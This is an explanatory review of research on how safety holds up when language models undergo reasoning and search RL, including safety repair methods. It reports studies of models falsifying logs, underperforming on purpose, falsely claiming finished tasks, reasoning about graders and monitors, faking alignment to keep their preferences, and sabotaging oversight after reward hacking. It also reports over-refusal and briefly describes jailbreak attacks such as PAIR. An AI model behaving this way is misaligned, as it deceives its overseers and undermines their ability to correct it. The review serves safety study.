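Search agents provide more direct evidence about RL from an instruct checkpoint. A search agent is a language model that writes queries, reads the results, and may search again before it answers. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 instruct models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.2 instruct model with 3 billion. They used GRPO in some runs and PPO in others. PPO is an older algorithm that trains a second network to estimate the expected reward.

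The model was trained on ordinary factual questions with verifiable rewards. A correct answer earned the full reward of 1 only if the model had reasoned and searched first, in the required format. A wrong answer in that format still earned 0.2 or 0.3. The model was therefore rewarded for searching even when its answer was wrong, and the reward did not depend on whether a query was harmful.

The researchers sent the models harmful requests and had a judge model rate the strength of the refusal, the safety of the whole response and the safety of each search query. They converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is safer. On plain requests, with searches limited to a stored copy of Wikipedia, the 7B Qwen instruct model's refusal score was 91.8 before RL and 92.5 after. Llama's rose from 96.2 to 97.1. With live web search, Qwen's refusal score fell from 95.8 to 91.1 after RL.

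A trained Qwen model often declined a harmful request and then searched for something harmless, such as the legal consequences of the crime. When it made its first search before it had declined, its queries tended to repeat the request, and it searched for more detail in later queries. The table shows the ranges across several versions of this test.

| Model and condition | Refusal | Response safety | Search safety |
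|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B base | 38.5 | 42.7 | 10.7 |
| Qwen 7B instruct, searching early | 75.3 | 74.8 | 37.0 |
| Qwen 7B instruct after RL, plain requests | 92.5 | 89.5 | 72.3 |
| Qwen 7B instruct after RL, searching early | 71.5–79.4 | 64.9–78.6 | 22.7–38.8 |
| Llama 3B base | 31.0 | 39.9 | 4.8 |
| Llama 3B instruct, searching early | 79.2 | 78.1 | 22.5 |
| Llama 3B instruct after RL, plain requests | 97.1 | 96.2 | 41.3 |
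| Llama 3B instruct after RL, searching early | 74.0–89.1 | 70.9–88.3 | 12.6–26.2 |

Yang and colleagues say that search safety fell by up to 68.6% in the Qwen models relative to the instruct models. That figure instead matches the drop from the RL model's score on plain requests (72.3) to its lowest score when it searched early (22.7). The instruct model, which had no search training, scored only about 37 when it searched early, so much of the weakness was present before RL.

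The effect of RL is smaller and mostly limited to the queries. The instruct models' refusal scores fall within the range of the RL models' scores, so RL did not clearly weaken refusal, even when the models searched early. The size of the remaining gap in search safety is uncertain because the instruct and RL scores may not come from exactly the same mix of tests. The direction of the gap is better supported, because search safety fell over 200 steps of GRPO while accuracy on factual questions rose. This happened in both model families, although the researchers ran each configuration only once.

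The reward plausibly explains this. A query that closely repeats a factual question often finds the answer, so RL reinforces the habit of repeating the question. When the request is harmful, the same habit produces a harmful query. Yang and colleagues also found a direction in the instruct models' activations that influences how harmful their queries are. After 200 training steps, the RL models' activations lay about 2.5 times as far towards the harmful end of this direction as the instruct models' did.

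The base models' scores serve as a lower bound. Yang and colleagues label these models only "base", but their example shows a base Qwen model after search RL, so the scores probably describe base models that had the same training. If so, this is one of the few direct comparisons of the two starting points under similar RL, and the models that started from instruct checkpoints scored much higher. Even when it searched early, the 7B Qwen model that started from one scored at least 71.5 for refusal and 22.7 for search safety, compared with 38.5 and 10.7 for the base model.

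### A penalty during search training

Yang and colleagues then changed the reward to discourage harmful searches:

reward = task reward − λ × max(0, h · d)

Here d is the harmful-search direction, scaled to length 1. A frozen copy of the instruct model reads the trained model's output up to the start of a query, and h is the copy's activation at that point, also scaled to length 1. The penalty applies only when h points towards the harmful end, and λ, set to 16, controls its size. The penalty is more targeted than a KL penalty.

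The training questions were all harmless, but about 10% of Qwen's queries and 14% of Llama's fell slightly on the harmful side of the direction, which was enough for the penalty to have an effect. After 200 steps, search safety when searching early was 39.7 for Qwen, against 37.0 for the instruct model, and 24.8 for Llama, against 22.5. Accuracy on factual questions hardly changed, but Llama's refusal score ended 4.4 points below the instruct model's.

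The penalty therefore restored the instruct models' level of search safety, but that level was low to begin with. As a control, the researchers repeated the training with a random direction and saw no improvement. However, the random direction never activated the penalty, so the run amounted to training without one, which limits what the control shows. They tested the method only on the kind of early search they had used to find the problem, and an attacker who knew about the penalty might get around it.

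### Search access and search training have separate effects

*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan et al., 2025) separated the effect of search access from the effect of RL. It tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as an ordinary chat model, as a search agent with no further training, and after RL on about 79,000 factual questions. The table shows harmful-compliance rates on RRB and StrongREJECT, which contain plain requests, and on WildTeaming, which contains jailbreaks.

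| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RRB | StrongREJECT | WildTeaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without search | 16.2% | 14.3% | 81.7% |
| With search, before RL | 29.1% | 27.3% | 83.9% |
| After PPO | 32.4% | 36.3% | 87.3% |
| After GRPO | 23.0% | 20.0% | 78.8% |
| After PPO with safety rewards | 2.2% | 0.2% | 1.9% |

Access to search nearly doubled the model's rate of harmful compliance on plain requests before any RL. Anyone who compared a trained search agent with an ordinary chat model would wrongly attribute this increase to RL. Compared with the search agent before RL, the rate on StrongREJECT rose by 9 points with PPO and fell by about 7 points with GRPO.

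Yang and colleagues found the opposite for search queries, with GRPO doing more damage than PPO. The two studies measured different things. Zhan and colleagues also used a larger KL penalty and an extra stabilising term with GRPO because they found it less stable. Either difference could explain the disagreement, so these results don't show that one algorithm is generally safer. The GRPO agent's safe answers were also less helpful than the untrained agent's, which suggests it may have become more likely to give a bare refusal.

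Harmful queries account for only part of the problem. When Zhan and colleagues blocked unsafe queries from the PPO agent, its harmful-compliance rate on StrongREJECT fell only from 36.3% to 31.1%. Adding safety prompts and rewards to the RL worked much better. The resulting 7B model almost never complied with harmful requests, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, stayed at 54.9%. A 3B model trained the same way still complied with 48.9% of the WildTeaming jailbreaks, even though the safety prompts came from WildTeaming's training set.

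### Safety training designed to survive later changes

Developers could instead make the instruct model's safety more durable before reasoning training begins. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) proposes Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization (FRPO) for this purpose. Ordinary safety RL maximises the current model's average safety reward. FRPO maximises the lowest average reward that later training could produce if it stayed within a set KL divergence of the current model.

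Suppose that the current model is π, later training turns it into Q, and r is the safety reward. If each unit of KL divergence costs λ, the worst case is

min over Q of { average reward under Q + λ × KL(Q ‖ π) } = −λ log E[exp(−r ÷ λ)]

where E is an average over the current model's answers. This is the mirror image of the result for ideal RL: the worst later change multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(−r ÷ λ), so unsafe answers that were rare become more common.

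In an invented example, model A always earns a safety reward of 0.8, while model B earns 1 on 90% of its answers and 0 on the other 10%, for an average of 0.9. Ordinary RL favors B because its average is higher. With λ at 0.2, A's robust score is still 0.8, but B's is −0.2 × log(0.9 × exp(−5) + 0.1), or about 0.45. FRPO therefore favors A, which has no unsafe answers for later training to amplify. As λ grows, the FRPO objective approaches that of GRPO.

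Sabbaghi and colleagues estimate a suitable λ by dividing the standard deviation of the reward by √(2ρ), where ρ is the expected KL divergence. In most of their fine-tuning runs, the KL divergence was 0.02 to 0.3 per token. With a reward standard deviation of about 0.07, this gives a λ between 0.09 and 0.35, and they chose 0.2.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a Mistral instruct model received safety training on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, with either FRPO or GRPO. The two methods produced similar safety at first. After SFT on general instructions or on GSM8K, the FRPO models refused more HarmBench requests and gave less harmful answers on StrongREJECT than the GRPO models. SFT on GSM8K raised the Mistral models' accuracy by similar amounts, from 48.7% to 56.2% for FRPO and from 48.4% to 55.5% for GRPO, so FRPO's safety advantage did not come from learning less during SFT.

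The same objective, FRPO, can protect other abilities. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics and then fine-tuned it on code. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 73.0% to 42.3% when the mathematics stage used GRPO, but only to 64.5% when it used FRPO with λ set to 2. Both versions scored about the same on code.

FRPO has not been tested against later reasoning RL. The closest experiment used RL to make the Mistral models more helpful, and all of them became less safe. Smaller values of λ preserved more safety but made the models slightly less helpful. Llama-3-RR, a model trained to produce incoherent text in place of unsafe answers, kept its safety better than the FRPO model after SFT on GSM8K.

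Reasoning RL could be a harder test of FRPO for two reasons. Sabbaghi and colleagues chose their KL range partly because helpfulness collapsed when fine-tuning moved the models further, but a long RL run may move a model past that range and still improve it. FRPO's safety reward also scored only responses to prompts, so the model got no direct training in writing safe search queries.

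## OpenAI's reasoning models: safety training added to a helpful-only model

OpenAI first trained its o-series reasoning models, which began with o1 in 2024, to reason as helpful-only models and taught them to refuse afterwards. Reasoning RL therefore had no trained refusals to weaken. DeepSeek also left R1's safety reward until the end, but OpenAI's safety stage is more elaborate because OpenAI teaches the model the text of a written policy and trains it to reason about that policy before it answers.

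### Helpful-only models

Unlike a base model, a helpful-only model has learned to do what users ask. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI made a helpful-only version of its chat model GPT-4o. The company removed safety-related questions and refusals from the fine-tuning data, then went further by using a reward model to train the model to answer every query.

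The helpful-only version of o3-mini, a small reasoning model, was trained without safety data but still refuses in some domains. In those domains, it is often easier to jailbreak than the ordinary o3-mini. Its refusals may come from pretraining, as refusals seem to in some base models.

Training a model to answer everything may also make it give misaligned answers. Helpful-only GPT-4o did so 7% of the time on a set of 44 questions, partly because it suggested suicide to vulnerable users who had not raised the subject. Wang and colleagues think the helpful-only training probably caused this. Fine-tuning the model on harmless text written by people then made it more misaligned. Ordinary training can therefore make a helpful-only model more harmful, even if it has no refusals to lose.

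### How deliberative alignment works

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), by Melody Guan and colleagues, describes the safety training method the company used for its o-series models. The method starts from a reasoning model trained for helpfulness "without any safety-relevant data".

The helpful-only model writes its own training examples. OpenAI gives it a request that may call for caution, with the relevant safety policy in the system prompt. The whole policy is too long to include every time, so each version covers one category of harm in detail and summarises the rest, as Rodriguez explains in *Inside Deliberative Alignment*. OpenAI instructs the model to analyse the request, cite the passages that apply, and decide whether to comply, refuse or give a limited safe answer. A model with no habit of refusing can still write a good refusal because the policy specifies when and how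 to refuse.

OpenAI also gives the policy to a second reasoning model, the judge, which scores each chain of thought and answer for correctness, helpfulness and compliance with the policy. OpenAI keeps only the high-scoring examples.

In the supervised stage, OpenAI deletes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the helpful-only model on the requests, chains of thought and answers. Without the policy in the prompt, the model has to learn both what the policy contains and how to apply it. Nobody needs to write the chains of thought or answers by hand.

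In the RL stage, the same judge rewards the model's answers to safety prompts, but it no longer has access to the chain of thought. Guan and colleagues hid it to reduce the chance of encouraging deceptive reasoning, according to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems*. By contrast, DeepSeek's safety reward model for R1 scored the reasoning too. Hiding the chain of thought from the judge should keep it more useful for monitoring, but this stage then does not directly penalise dangerous detail in it.

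OpenAI illustrates the result with a request encoded by shifting each letter along the alphabet. The user wanted an untraceable way to pay for a website and told the model not to print the decoded message. In its chain of thought, o1 decoded the text, identified the attempt to bypass its training and referred to the policy on facilitating wrongdoing. It then refused the request.

### What each stage adds

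Guan and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace part of a method. In the paper's introduction, which *LLMs之o3* reprints with a Chinese translation, they conclude that the supervised stage gives the model a strong initial tendency to reason about safety and that RL refines this reasoning. In another ablation, the model was given the policy when it answered but was not trained on it. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise Analysis*, a consultancy's summary, reports that this worked significantly worse than the full method. So a model that can read the rules and reason about them may not follow them reliably. Neither finding comes from comparing a helpful-only start with an instruct start.

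In 2024, OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found that o1 was better both at resisting StrongREJECT jailbreaks and at answering the harmless prompts in XSTest. These scores are now mainly of historical interest because newer models have replaced all four. The comparison is also weak evidence about the effect of training order, since o1 differed from the other models in many ways, including its ability to reason at length before answering.

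Later work questions how much the written policy contributes. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* found that citing extensive safety rules did not reliably make models less harmful and systematically made them less helpful. Training on simple rules together with example cases gave more robust results. The starting model may also still matter after deliberative alignment. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) proposes improving safety at inference time by attributing unsafe behaviour to the base model.

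### What OpenAI has disclosed since

For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI kept both safety stages and again began them from a model that could already reason. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a new reward for the RL stage:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose a dangerous but detailed answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a safe general explanation scores 0.6 and 1. Their rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so RL favours the explanation. Under the earlier approach, the reward depended on whether the model correctly refused.

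To test the change, Yuan and colleagues trained two models similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. The model trained with the new reward was safer on requests that could serve good or bad ends, and about as safe on plainly malicious ones. Its safe answers to malicious requests also scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. The new reward improves the content of OpenAI's safety training, but the experiment did not test when that training should happen.

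*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, examines a portion of o3's RL for capabilities that took place before any safety or alignment training. The researchers looked for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model when this is not part of the task. During this RL, the share of alignment tests in which o3 said it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tasks.

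The next table compares a late checkpoint from that RL with the released o3. The misaligned action is falsifying a log in the first test, deliberately underperforming in the second, and falsely claiming to have finished an impossible programming task in the third.

| Test | Misaligned actions, before → released | Metagaming, before → released |
|---|---|---|
| Log falsification | 95.2% → 0.7% | 54.9% → 2.7% |
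| Deliberate underperformance | 1.7% → 10.8% | 23.5% → 54.5% |
| Impossible coding task | not given | 62.1% → 58.3% |

The first row shows how much a model can improve after capability training. OpenAI's researchers don't yet know whether o3 stopped falsifying logs for the right reasons or learned not to mention its reasoning about oversight. The result in the second row got worse. Other training may have taken place between the two checkpoints, so safety training may not explain every change. The tests also measure dishonest behaviour in simulated tasks, which may not track how often a model fulfils harmful requests.

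During RL, o3's rate of misaligned actions rose or stayed high in many of the tests. When the model had to report its answers to a survey about seeking power, however, the rate fluctuated but ended close to where it began, so the RL itself did not clearly make o3 more misaligned in every test.

### Rewarding bad answers

Wang and colleagues compared models with and without safety training more directly. They were studying emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow area makes it misbehave in many others. They applied further RL to o3-mini and its helpful-only version in code, health, law and car maintenance. One grader rewarded insecure code or inaccurate advice, and a second, used for comparison, rewarded good responses.

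The researchers then asked the models 44 unrelated questions, such as what they would do if they ruled the world. A GPT-4o grader counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. As training on bad answers continued, the models became more misaligned but also less coherent, so for each run the researchers used the latest checkpoint that gave less than 5% incoherent answers and stayed within a 15% limit on a looser measure of incoherence.

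Models from both starting points became significantly misaligned in many of the areas, the helpful-only models substantially more so. Alternative characters, such as a "bad boy" persona, also appeared much more often in the misaligned models' chains of thought than in those of models trained with the accurate grader.

In supervised training, however, ordinary and helpful-only GPT-4o became misaligned to a similar degree. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned both models on sets of 6,000 examples of either bad advice or insecure code. They suggest that the initial model matters more in RL, where training reinforces the answers it produces.

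Safety training could protect a model by making malicious answers rarer at the start of RL. Suppose, in a simplified example with invented numbers, that both versions of o3-mini answer a medical question with an innocent mistake 10% of the time. The safety-trained version also gives maliciously bad advice 0.1% of the time, and the helpful-only version does so 2% of the time. The grader rewards both kinds of wrong answer equally. If RL raises their probabilities in proportion until the model gives only wrong answers, malicious advice makes up 0.1 ÷ 10.1, or about 1%, of the safety-trained model's answers and 2 ÷ 12, or about 17%, of the helpful-only model's answers.

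The size of this protection is uncertain for two reasons. The selected checkpoints may come from different points in training, so one model may have learned more from the bad grader than the other. The helpful-only model may also have given more misaligned answers from the start, as helpful-only GPT-4o did. If so, part of the final gap existed before training with the bad grader.

The experiment also used a deliberately incorrect grader, so it tests how well a model resists bad rewards and does not predict how much safety a model would lose while learning mathematics. In o3's capability training, successful reward hacking was very rare, and OpenAI found no misaligned personas in the chains of thought.

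Accidental flaws in a reward can still lead to reward hacking. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems. It gave no misaligned answers to the 44 questions, but it became more likely to deceive users and sabotage oversight. Accidental flaws may therefore do narrower damage than a grader that rewards bad advice, and a general test of misalignment could miss that damage.

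### Adding safety before or after reasoning

One reason to delay safety training is that capability training can't erode refusals a model hasn't yet learned. This is an inference from the losses other researchers measured in instruct models. Another reason, given by OpenAI, is that a better reasoner can make better use of safety training. For example, o1 had to work out what the user was asking in the encoded request before it could apply the policy.

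Adding safety training after reasoning training may also make policies easier to change. Guan and colleagues expect OpenAI's rules to keep evolving, and their method generates new training examples directly from the text of the rules. A developer who saved the helpful-only checkpoint could presumably rerun the safety stages under a new policy without repeating the reasoning training.

A drawback of adding safety training last is that the developer has a capable model that will help with almost anything until the safety stages are complete. A reader commenting on *On Deliberative Alignment* compares this to an engineer who builds something unsafe and then uses it to add the safety at the end. Even if the released model were safe, someone could steal the earlier checkpoint or misuse it inside the company. Training safety first would reduce this risk during development, but only for as long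 as the model kept refusing harmful requests.

In *On Deliberative Alignment*, Zvi Mowshowitz raises the more speculative concern that a model trained to be purely helpful might recognise safety training as an attempt to change it, and behave well during training to preserve its existing preferences. The findings on o3 lend this some support, because the model was already reasoning about graders and oversight before its safety training began. OpenAI's researchers warn that such a model could get through alignment training by working out what the graders reward, but they did not find that o3 was protecting earlier preferences.

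Wang and colleagues' RL results are the best evidence for adding safety earlier, since the safety-trained models became less misaligned when given bad rewards. But they still became misaligned, so developers would need good rewards even with earlier safety training. Once a developer notices the damage, undoing it may also take little training. When the researchers fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, its misaligned answers almost disappeared. That model had become misaligned through supervised training, so the same repair might work less well after RL.

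Safety training can also fail to stop the habits that capability RL encourages. Axel Højmark, a researcher at Apollo Research, describes a model that began to reason more about how to score well in evaluations when it received more capability training after safety training. In a test for deliberate underperformance, it often misread what was expected of it, concluded that it should do badly, and did so. OpenAI's researchers mention the same pattern but have not studied it in depth. A developer who does safety training first would therefore probably need to test the model's safety again after RL, and perhaps repeat the training.

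For ordinary reasoning RL with reliable answer checkers, these results favour doing most of the safety training afterwards, if the developer can secure the intermediate checkpoint. When rewards are less reliable, as they often are for open-ended tasks, some earlier safety training looks worthwhile even if a later stage has to repeat it.

Developers can also train both together. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's usual RL data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. A second model started from the same point and used the same amount of computation, but trained only on the usual data. The first model did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of alignment and related behaviour, and averaged 9.1 percentage points better across all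 53. Its improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and it did significantly worse on three.

In another run, the 5% consisted only of health conversations. The model's score for avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks still rose from 13.6% to 40.0%, so the benefit extended well beyond health. The model trained on the full range of traits also kept more of its good behaviour when the researchers later fine-tuned it to give unsafe medical answers. Mixing in safety data therefore offers some of the protection of earlier safety training without starting from a finished instruct model. Jagadeesh and colleagues did not compare mixing in the data with using all of it before or after the usual RL.

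## How much safety training each starting point needs afterwards

A developer who starts from a base model and leaves safety training until after the reasoning stage has to do all of it then, while one who starts from an instruct model may have to restore the safety behavior that reasoning training removed. Published repairs suggest that neither takes much data. Researchers have reduced compliance with harmful requests using a few thousand examples, and in one case 30 prompts. The side effects vary much more. Some repaired models refuse most harmless questions that sound dangerous, and some lose several points of reasoning accuracy.

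### Tracing repaired models to their starting checkpoints

Papers on safety repair often leave the original checkpoint unclear, and "base" sometimes refers to an instruct model. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025), for example, calls Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct the "base model" for its method, TARS. Papers also disagree about the origin of VibeThinker-3B. Latif and colleagues treat it as a reasoning-tuned version of the instruct model Qwen2.5-3B, but its developers, who are more likely to be right, write in *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) that they built it on the base model Qwen2.5-Coder-3B.

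AlphaAlign-Zero is the simplest safety training for a base model. In *AlphaAlign*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied RL to the base version of Qwen2.5-3B without any reasoning training or safety examples. They rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and penalized it for refusing harmless ones.

Many other repairs use the small models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1. According to DeepSeek's R1 paper, the versions with up to 32 billion parameters started from base models, including Qwen2.5-Math-7B for the 7B version, and only the 70B version started from an instruct model. STAR-1 (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 1,000 curated safety-reasoning examples for such models. *RealSafe-R1* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used 15,000 examples, and *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) measured how STAR-1 affects reasoning.

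| Repaired model | Original start | Safety training | Harm, before → after | Reasoning, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaAlign-Zero, 3B | Base | RL with a safety reward only | Safer than the official instruct model | No reasoning stage to lose |
| VibeThinker-3B | Base | Evolution strategies, 30 prompts | 15.4% → 9.9% unsafe | MATH-200: 93.0% → 92.5% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B with STAR-1 | Base (mathematics) | SFT, 1,000 examples | 54.6% → 6.7% unsafe | AIME 2024: 46.3% → 46.9% |
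| RealSafe-R1, 7B | Base (mathematics) | SFT, 15,000 examples | StrongREJECT score: 0.44 → 0.00 | AIME 2024: 62.2% → 59.1% |
| AlphaAlign, 3B | Instruct | RL with safety and helpfulness rewards | PAIR jailbreaks: 67.7% → 4.6% | GSM8K: +4.4 points |
| TARS, 1.5B | Instruct | SFT on 3,600 traces, then RL on 2,000 prompts | PAIR jailbreaks: about 6% afterwards | Better than with SFT alone |
| s1.1-7B, from the self-jailbreaking study | Instruct | A little safety reasoning mixed into the SFT data | StrongREJECT: 80.2% → 4.9% | – |

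The harm figures come from different tests and judges, so they can't be ranked against each other. One of the tests, PAIR, is an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until another complies. The amount of safety data doesn't depend clearly on the starting point either, since the smallest and largest safety datasets in the table were both used on models that began as base models. The R1-distilled models and s1.1 learned to reason by imitation, so the safety training they needed may not predict what a model needs after RL.

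Olmo 3 allows a better comparison of how much unsafe behavior each route leaves to fix, because all of its 7B versions share one base model. Latif and colleagues found that the base model's final answers on SORRY-Bench were unsafe 39.0% of the time. Zero RL lowered that rate to 35.1% when done on mathematics, 25.7% on code and 10.3% on instruction following, but raised it to 55.7% on general tasks. The rate was 3.0% for the ordinary instruct branch after SFT alone, and 7.6% for the reasoning model trained with SFT, DPO and RL.

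A developer repairing the mathematics version would therefore start with a harmful answer rate of about 35%, compared with 8% for the reasoning model with the fuller pipeline. But the first stage of the instruct branch removed nearly all of the base model's harmful answers, so the larger gap may not be hard to close. Because the branches differ in data and objectives as well as in order, these figures give only a rough estimate of how much safety training each model needs and don't isolate the effect of the starting point.

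### Why safety RL needs a model that sometimes refuses

RL can reinforce only answers that the model already gives sometimes. With GRPO, the model also learns nothing from a request when all eight of its answers earn the same reward. This happens when all eight comply or all eight refuse, though in the second case the model has little left to learn.

Let p be the probability that the model refuses a given request. If it samples eight answers independently, and the reward depends only on whether each one is a refusal, then

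probability of a group with equal rewards = p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸

| Probability of refusing, p | Groups that teach nothing |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% |
| 2% | 85% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 40% | 2% |
| 98% | 85% |

At p = 2%, about 15 groups in 100 provide a training signal, compared with about 98 at p = 40%. The model that refuses more often therefore gets over six times as many useful comparisons from the same number of samples. Larger groups help, but even with 32 answers per request, which requires four times as many samples, a model that refuses 2% of the time would still produce a uniform group about half the time.

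The formula applies to each request separately, so an average refusal rate can be misleading. Suppose two models each refuse 40% of the time overall. The first has a 40% chance of refusing each request, so nearly all of its groups are mixed. The second always refuses 40% of the requests and never refuses the rest, so none of its groups are mixed and GRPO can't improve it.

If an instruct model keeps some of its refusals through reasoning training, safety RL can reinforce them, which favours starting from an instruct model. But a base model may refuse erratically, and GRPO can learn from the difference when a model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes complies. A reasoning model that consistently complies could therefore be harder to make safe with GRPO than a less trained model with the same average rate of harm.

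### Groups in which every answer is unsafe

In October 2026, Chen, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* that this is a practical problem. They applied GRPO with a yes-or-no safety reward to Qwen3 and R1-distilled models, and found that all eight answers were unsafe in half of the groups. On difficult harmful requests, the share of unsafe answers stayed high while their meanings became more varied.

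Their explanation for the growing variety involves the entropy bonus that some recipes add to keep a model exploring. When every answer to a prompt is unsafe and earns the same reward, the reward drops out of the objective and two terms remain:

−a × KL(trained model ‖ reference model) + b × entropy of the trained model

Here a and b are the weights on the KL penalty and the entropy bonus. Maximising this sum over the available unsafe answers makes the probability of each one proportional to

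(its probability under the reference model)^(a ÷ (a + b))

If the reference model gives one unsafe answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the two weights are equal, the exponent is one half. The square roots of 0.9 and 0.1 have a ratio of three to one, so the trained model gives the two answers 75% and 25% of the time, which makes its harmful answers more varied. Without an entropy bonus, the exponent is 1 and the proportions don't change, so the many recipes that omit the bonus have only the first problem, the missing signal.

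Chen and colleagues propose Beacon, which adds a supervised loss on a safe reference answer for harmful requests. This gives the model an example of a good response even when it has produced none. Beacon also discards the quarter of sampled answers with the least contrast in reward, and applies a KL penalty only on harmless prompts, so the penalty doesn't keep the model close to its old answers on harmful ones.

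On Qwen3-8B, plain GRPO reduced the average safety error from 19.6% to 15.5%. This error averages the rates of harmful responses on three test sets and the rate of over-refusal on XSTest. SFT followed by GRPO reached 12.5%, and Beacon reached 1.9%. Three other methods for handling uniform groups, in which every response gets the same reward, did slightly worse than plain GRPO. They were not designed for safety.

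An ablation suggests that uniform groups explain only part of plain GRPO's error. With only the filter, Beacon had an error of 5.2%, a third of plain GRPO's. Discarding answers can't create a signal where all the rewards are equal, so plain GRPO must have had other weaknesses, or the two runs differed in some other way. Adding the safe reference answers lowered the error to 2.4% and raised the share of safe answers during training from 24% to 50%, but it also increased over-refusal from 10.2% to 14.4%. Treating harmless prompts separately then cut over-refusal to 1.2%.

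### Getting the first refusals from a prompt or from light fine-tuning

AlphaAlign-Zero's first refusals come from its prompt template, which contains instructions to assess the safety of each question and to write a set refusal phrase if the question is unsafe. Zhang and colleagues included the assessment partly to make correct responses more likely at the outset, which gives RL more to reinforce. They use PPO, which doesn't depend on contrasts within a group of responses but still needs some good answers to reward.

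The reward checks the format and searches the final answer for stock refusal phrases, but it doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning. The base model still learned to recognise harmful requests early in training, and then refused harmless ones less often. It ended up safer than Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which Alibaba had put through a full post-training pipeline.

That comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is. The official model complies with only 3.5% of plain StrongREJECT requests, but it is weak against jailbreaks, and PAIR succeeds 67.7% of the time. The evaluation also begins with a check for refusal phrases, much like the one that supplied the reward. And because AlphaAlign-Zero never had reasoning RL, it shows that a base model can learn refusals with little training, but not that this would still hold after months of RL on mathematics and code.

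The same method also improved instruct models when a helpfulness reward was added. Afterwards, fewer than 5% of PAIR attacks on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct succeeded, and the model answered slightly more harmless questions than before. The paper reports that the method maintains or improves general ability, but in its own results Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct lost 8.3 points on GSM8K.

TARS relies on a short round of SFT instead. Kim and colleagues collected about 3,600 of R1's responses to 1,000 harmful prompts and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on them for three passes at a low learning rate. The aim was to teach the model to reason about such requests in varied ways, so they did not require the responses to be safe. They then trained the model with GRPO, rewarding safe answers to harmful prompts and helpful answers to harmless ones.

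When Kim and colleagues made SFT more thorough by raising the learning rate and doubling the number of passes, the model reasoned more confidently about safety before RL but had a worse balance between safety and over-refusal after it. They attribute this to a loss of variety in the model's answers. This is consistent with the equal-reward calculation, in which a model that always responds the same way gives GRPO no differences in reward to learn from. SimpleRL-Zoo similarly found that more SFT before RL reduced the eventual gains in mathematics.

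Training on harmful prompts alone also failed. The reward soon reached its maximum, the responses became very short, and the model began refusing harmless questions. Kim and colleagues prevented this by mixing in ordinary requests and questions that only look harmful. With the same prompts and matched compute, RL did better than more SFT. When it completed its reasoning in the proper format, the RL model resisted 94.5% of PAIR attacks, compared with 73.0% for the SFT model.

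### Repairing VibeThinker-3B with 30 prompts

VibeThinker-3B went through SFT on reasoning and general chat, then RL on mathematics, code and science, and finally RL on instruction following. Xu and colleagues mention "general alignment examples" in that last stage but don't describe any refusal training. Latif and colleagues tried to make the finished model safer with evolution strategies, which change its weights by trial and error instead of by calculating gradients.

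At each step they made 30 copies of the model and added different random noise to the weights of each. Every copy answered 10 prompts, and a judge scored the answers for safety on harmful prompts and for helpfulness on harmless ones. The model then moved towards the noise that had scored well:

new weights = current weights + α × (score-weighted average of the noise) − α × λ × (current weights − starting weights)

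The last term pulls the model back towards its starting point. With α at 0.0005 and λ at 10, it removes 0.5% of the accumulated change at every step, so after 150 steps about 47% of the first step's change remains. Unlike a KL penalty, it limits how far every weight moves.

The whole training set contained 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts. During training, Latif and colleagues used a system prompt to instruct the model to refuse dangerous requests, so that safe answers would be common enough to learn from. They removed the system prompt for the test, which used 200 new harmful requests with eight responses to each.

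| Version of VibeThinker-3B | Training prompts | Unsafe responses | MATH-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | – | 15.4% | 93.0% |
| Evolution strategies with anchor | 30 | 9.9% | 92.5% |
| Evolution strategies without anchor | 30 | 13.8% | 91.5% |
| GRPO | 1,000 | 15.2% | 88.0% |

The anchored version reduced unsafe responses by 5.5 points, with a 95% interval of 3.5 to 7.6, and answered one fewer mathematics problem correctly. The anchor was the only difference between the two evolution runs, so it probably explains the 3.8-point gap between them. GRPO had no clear effect on safety, and the model answered ten fewer mathematics problems correctly. Earlier GRPO runs with 30 to 800 prompts ended with unsafe response rates between 16.6% and 23.7%, no better than the untreated model.

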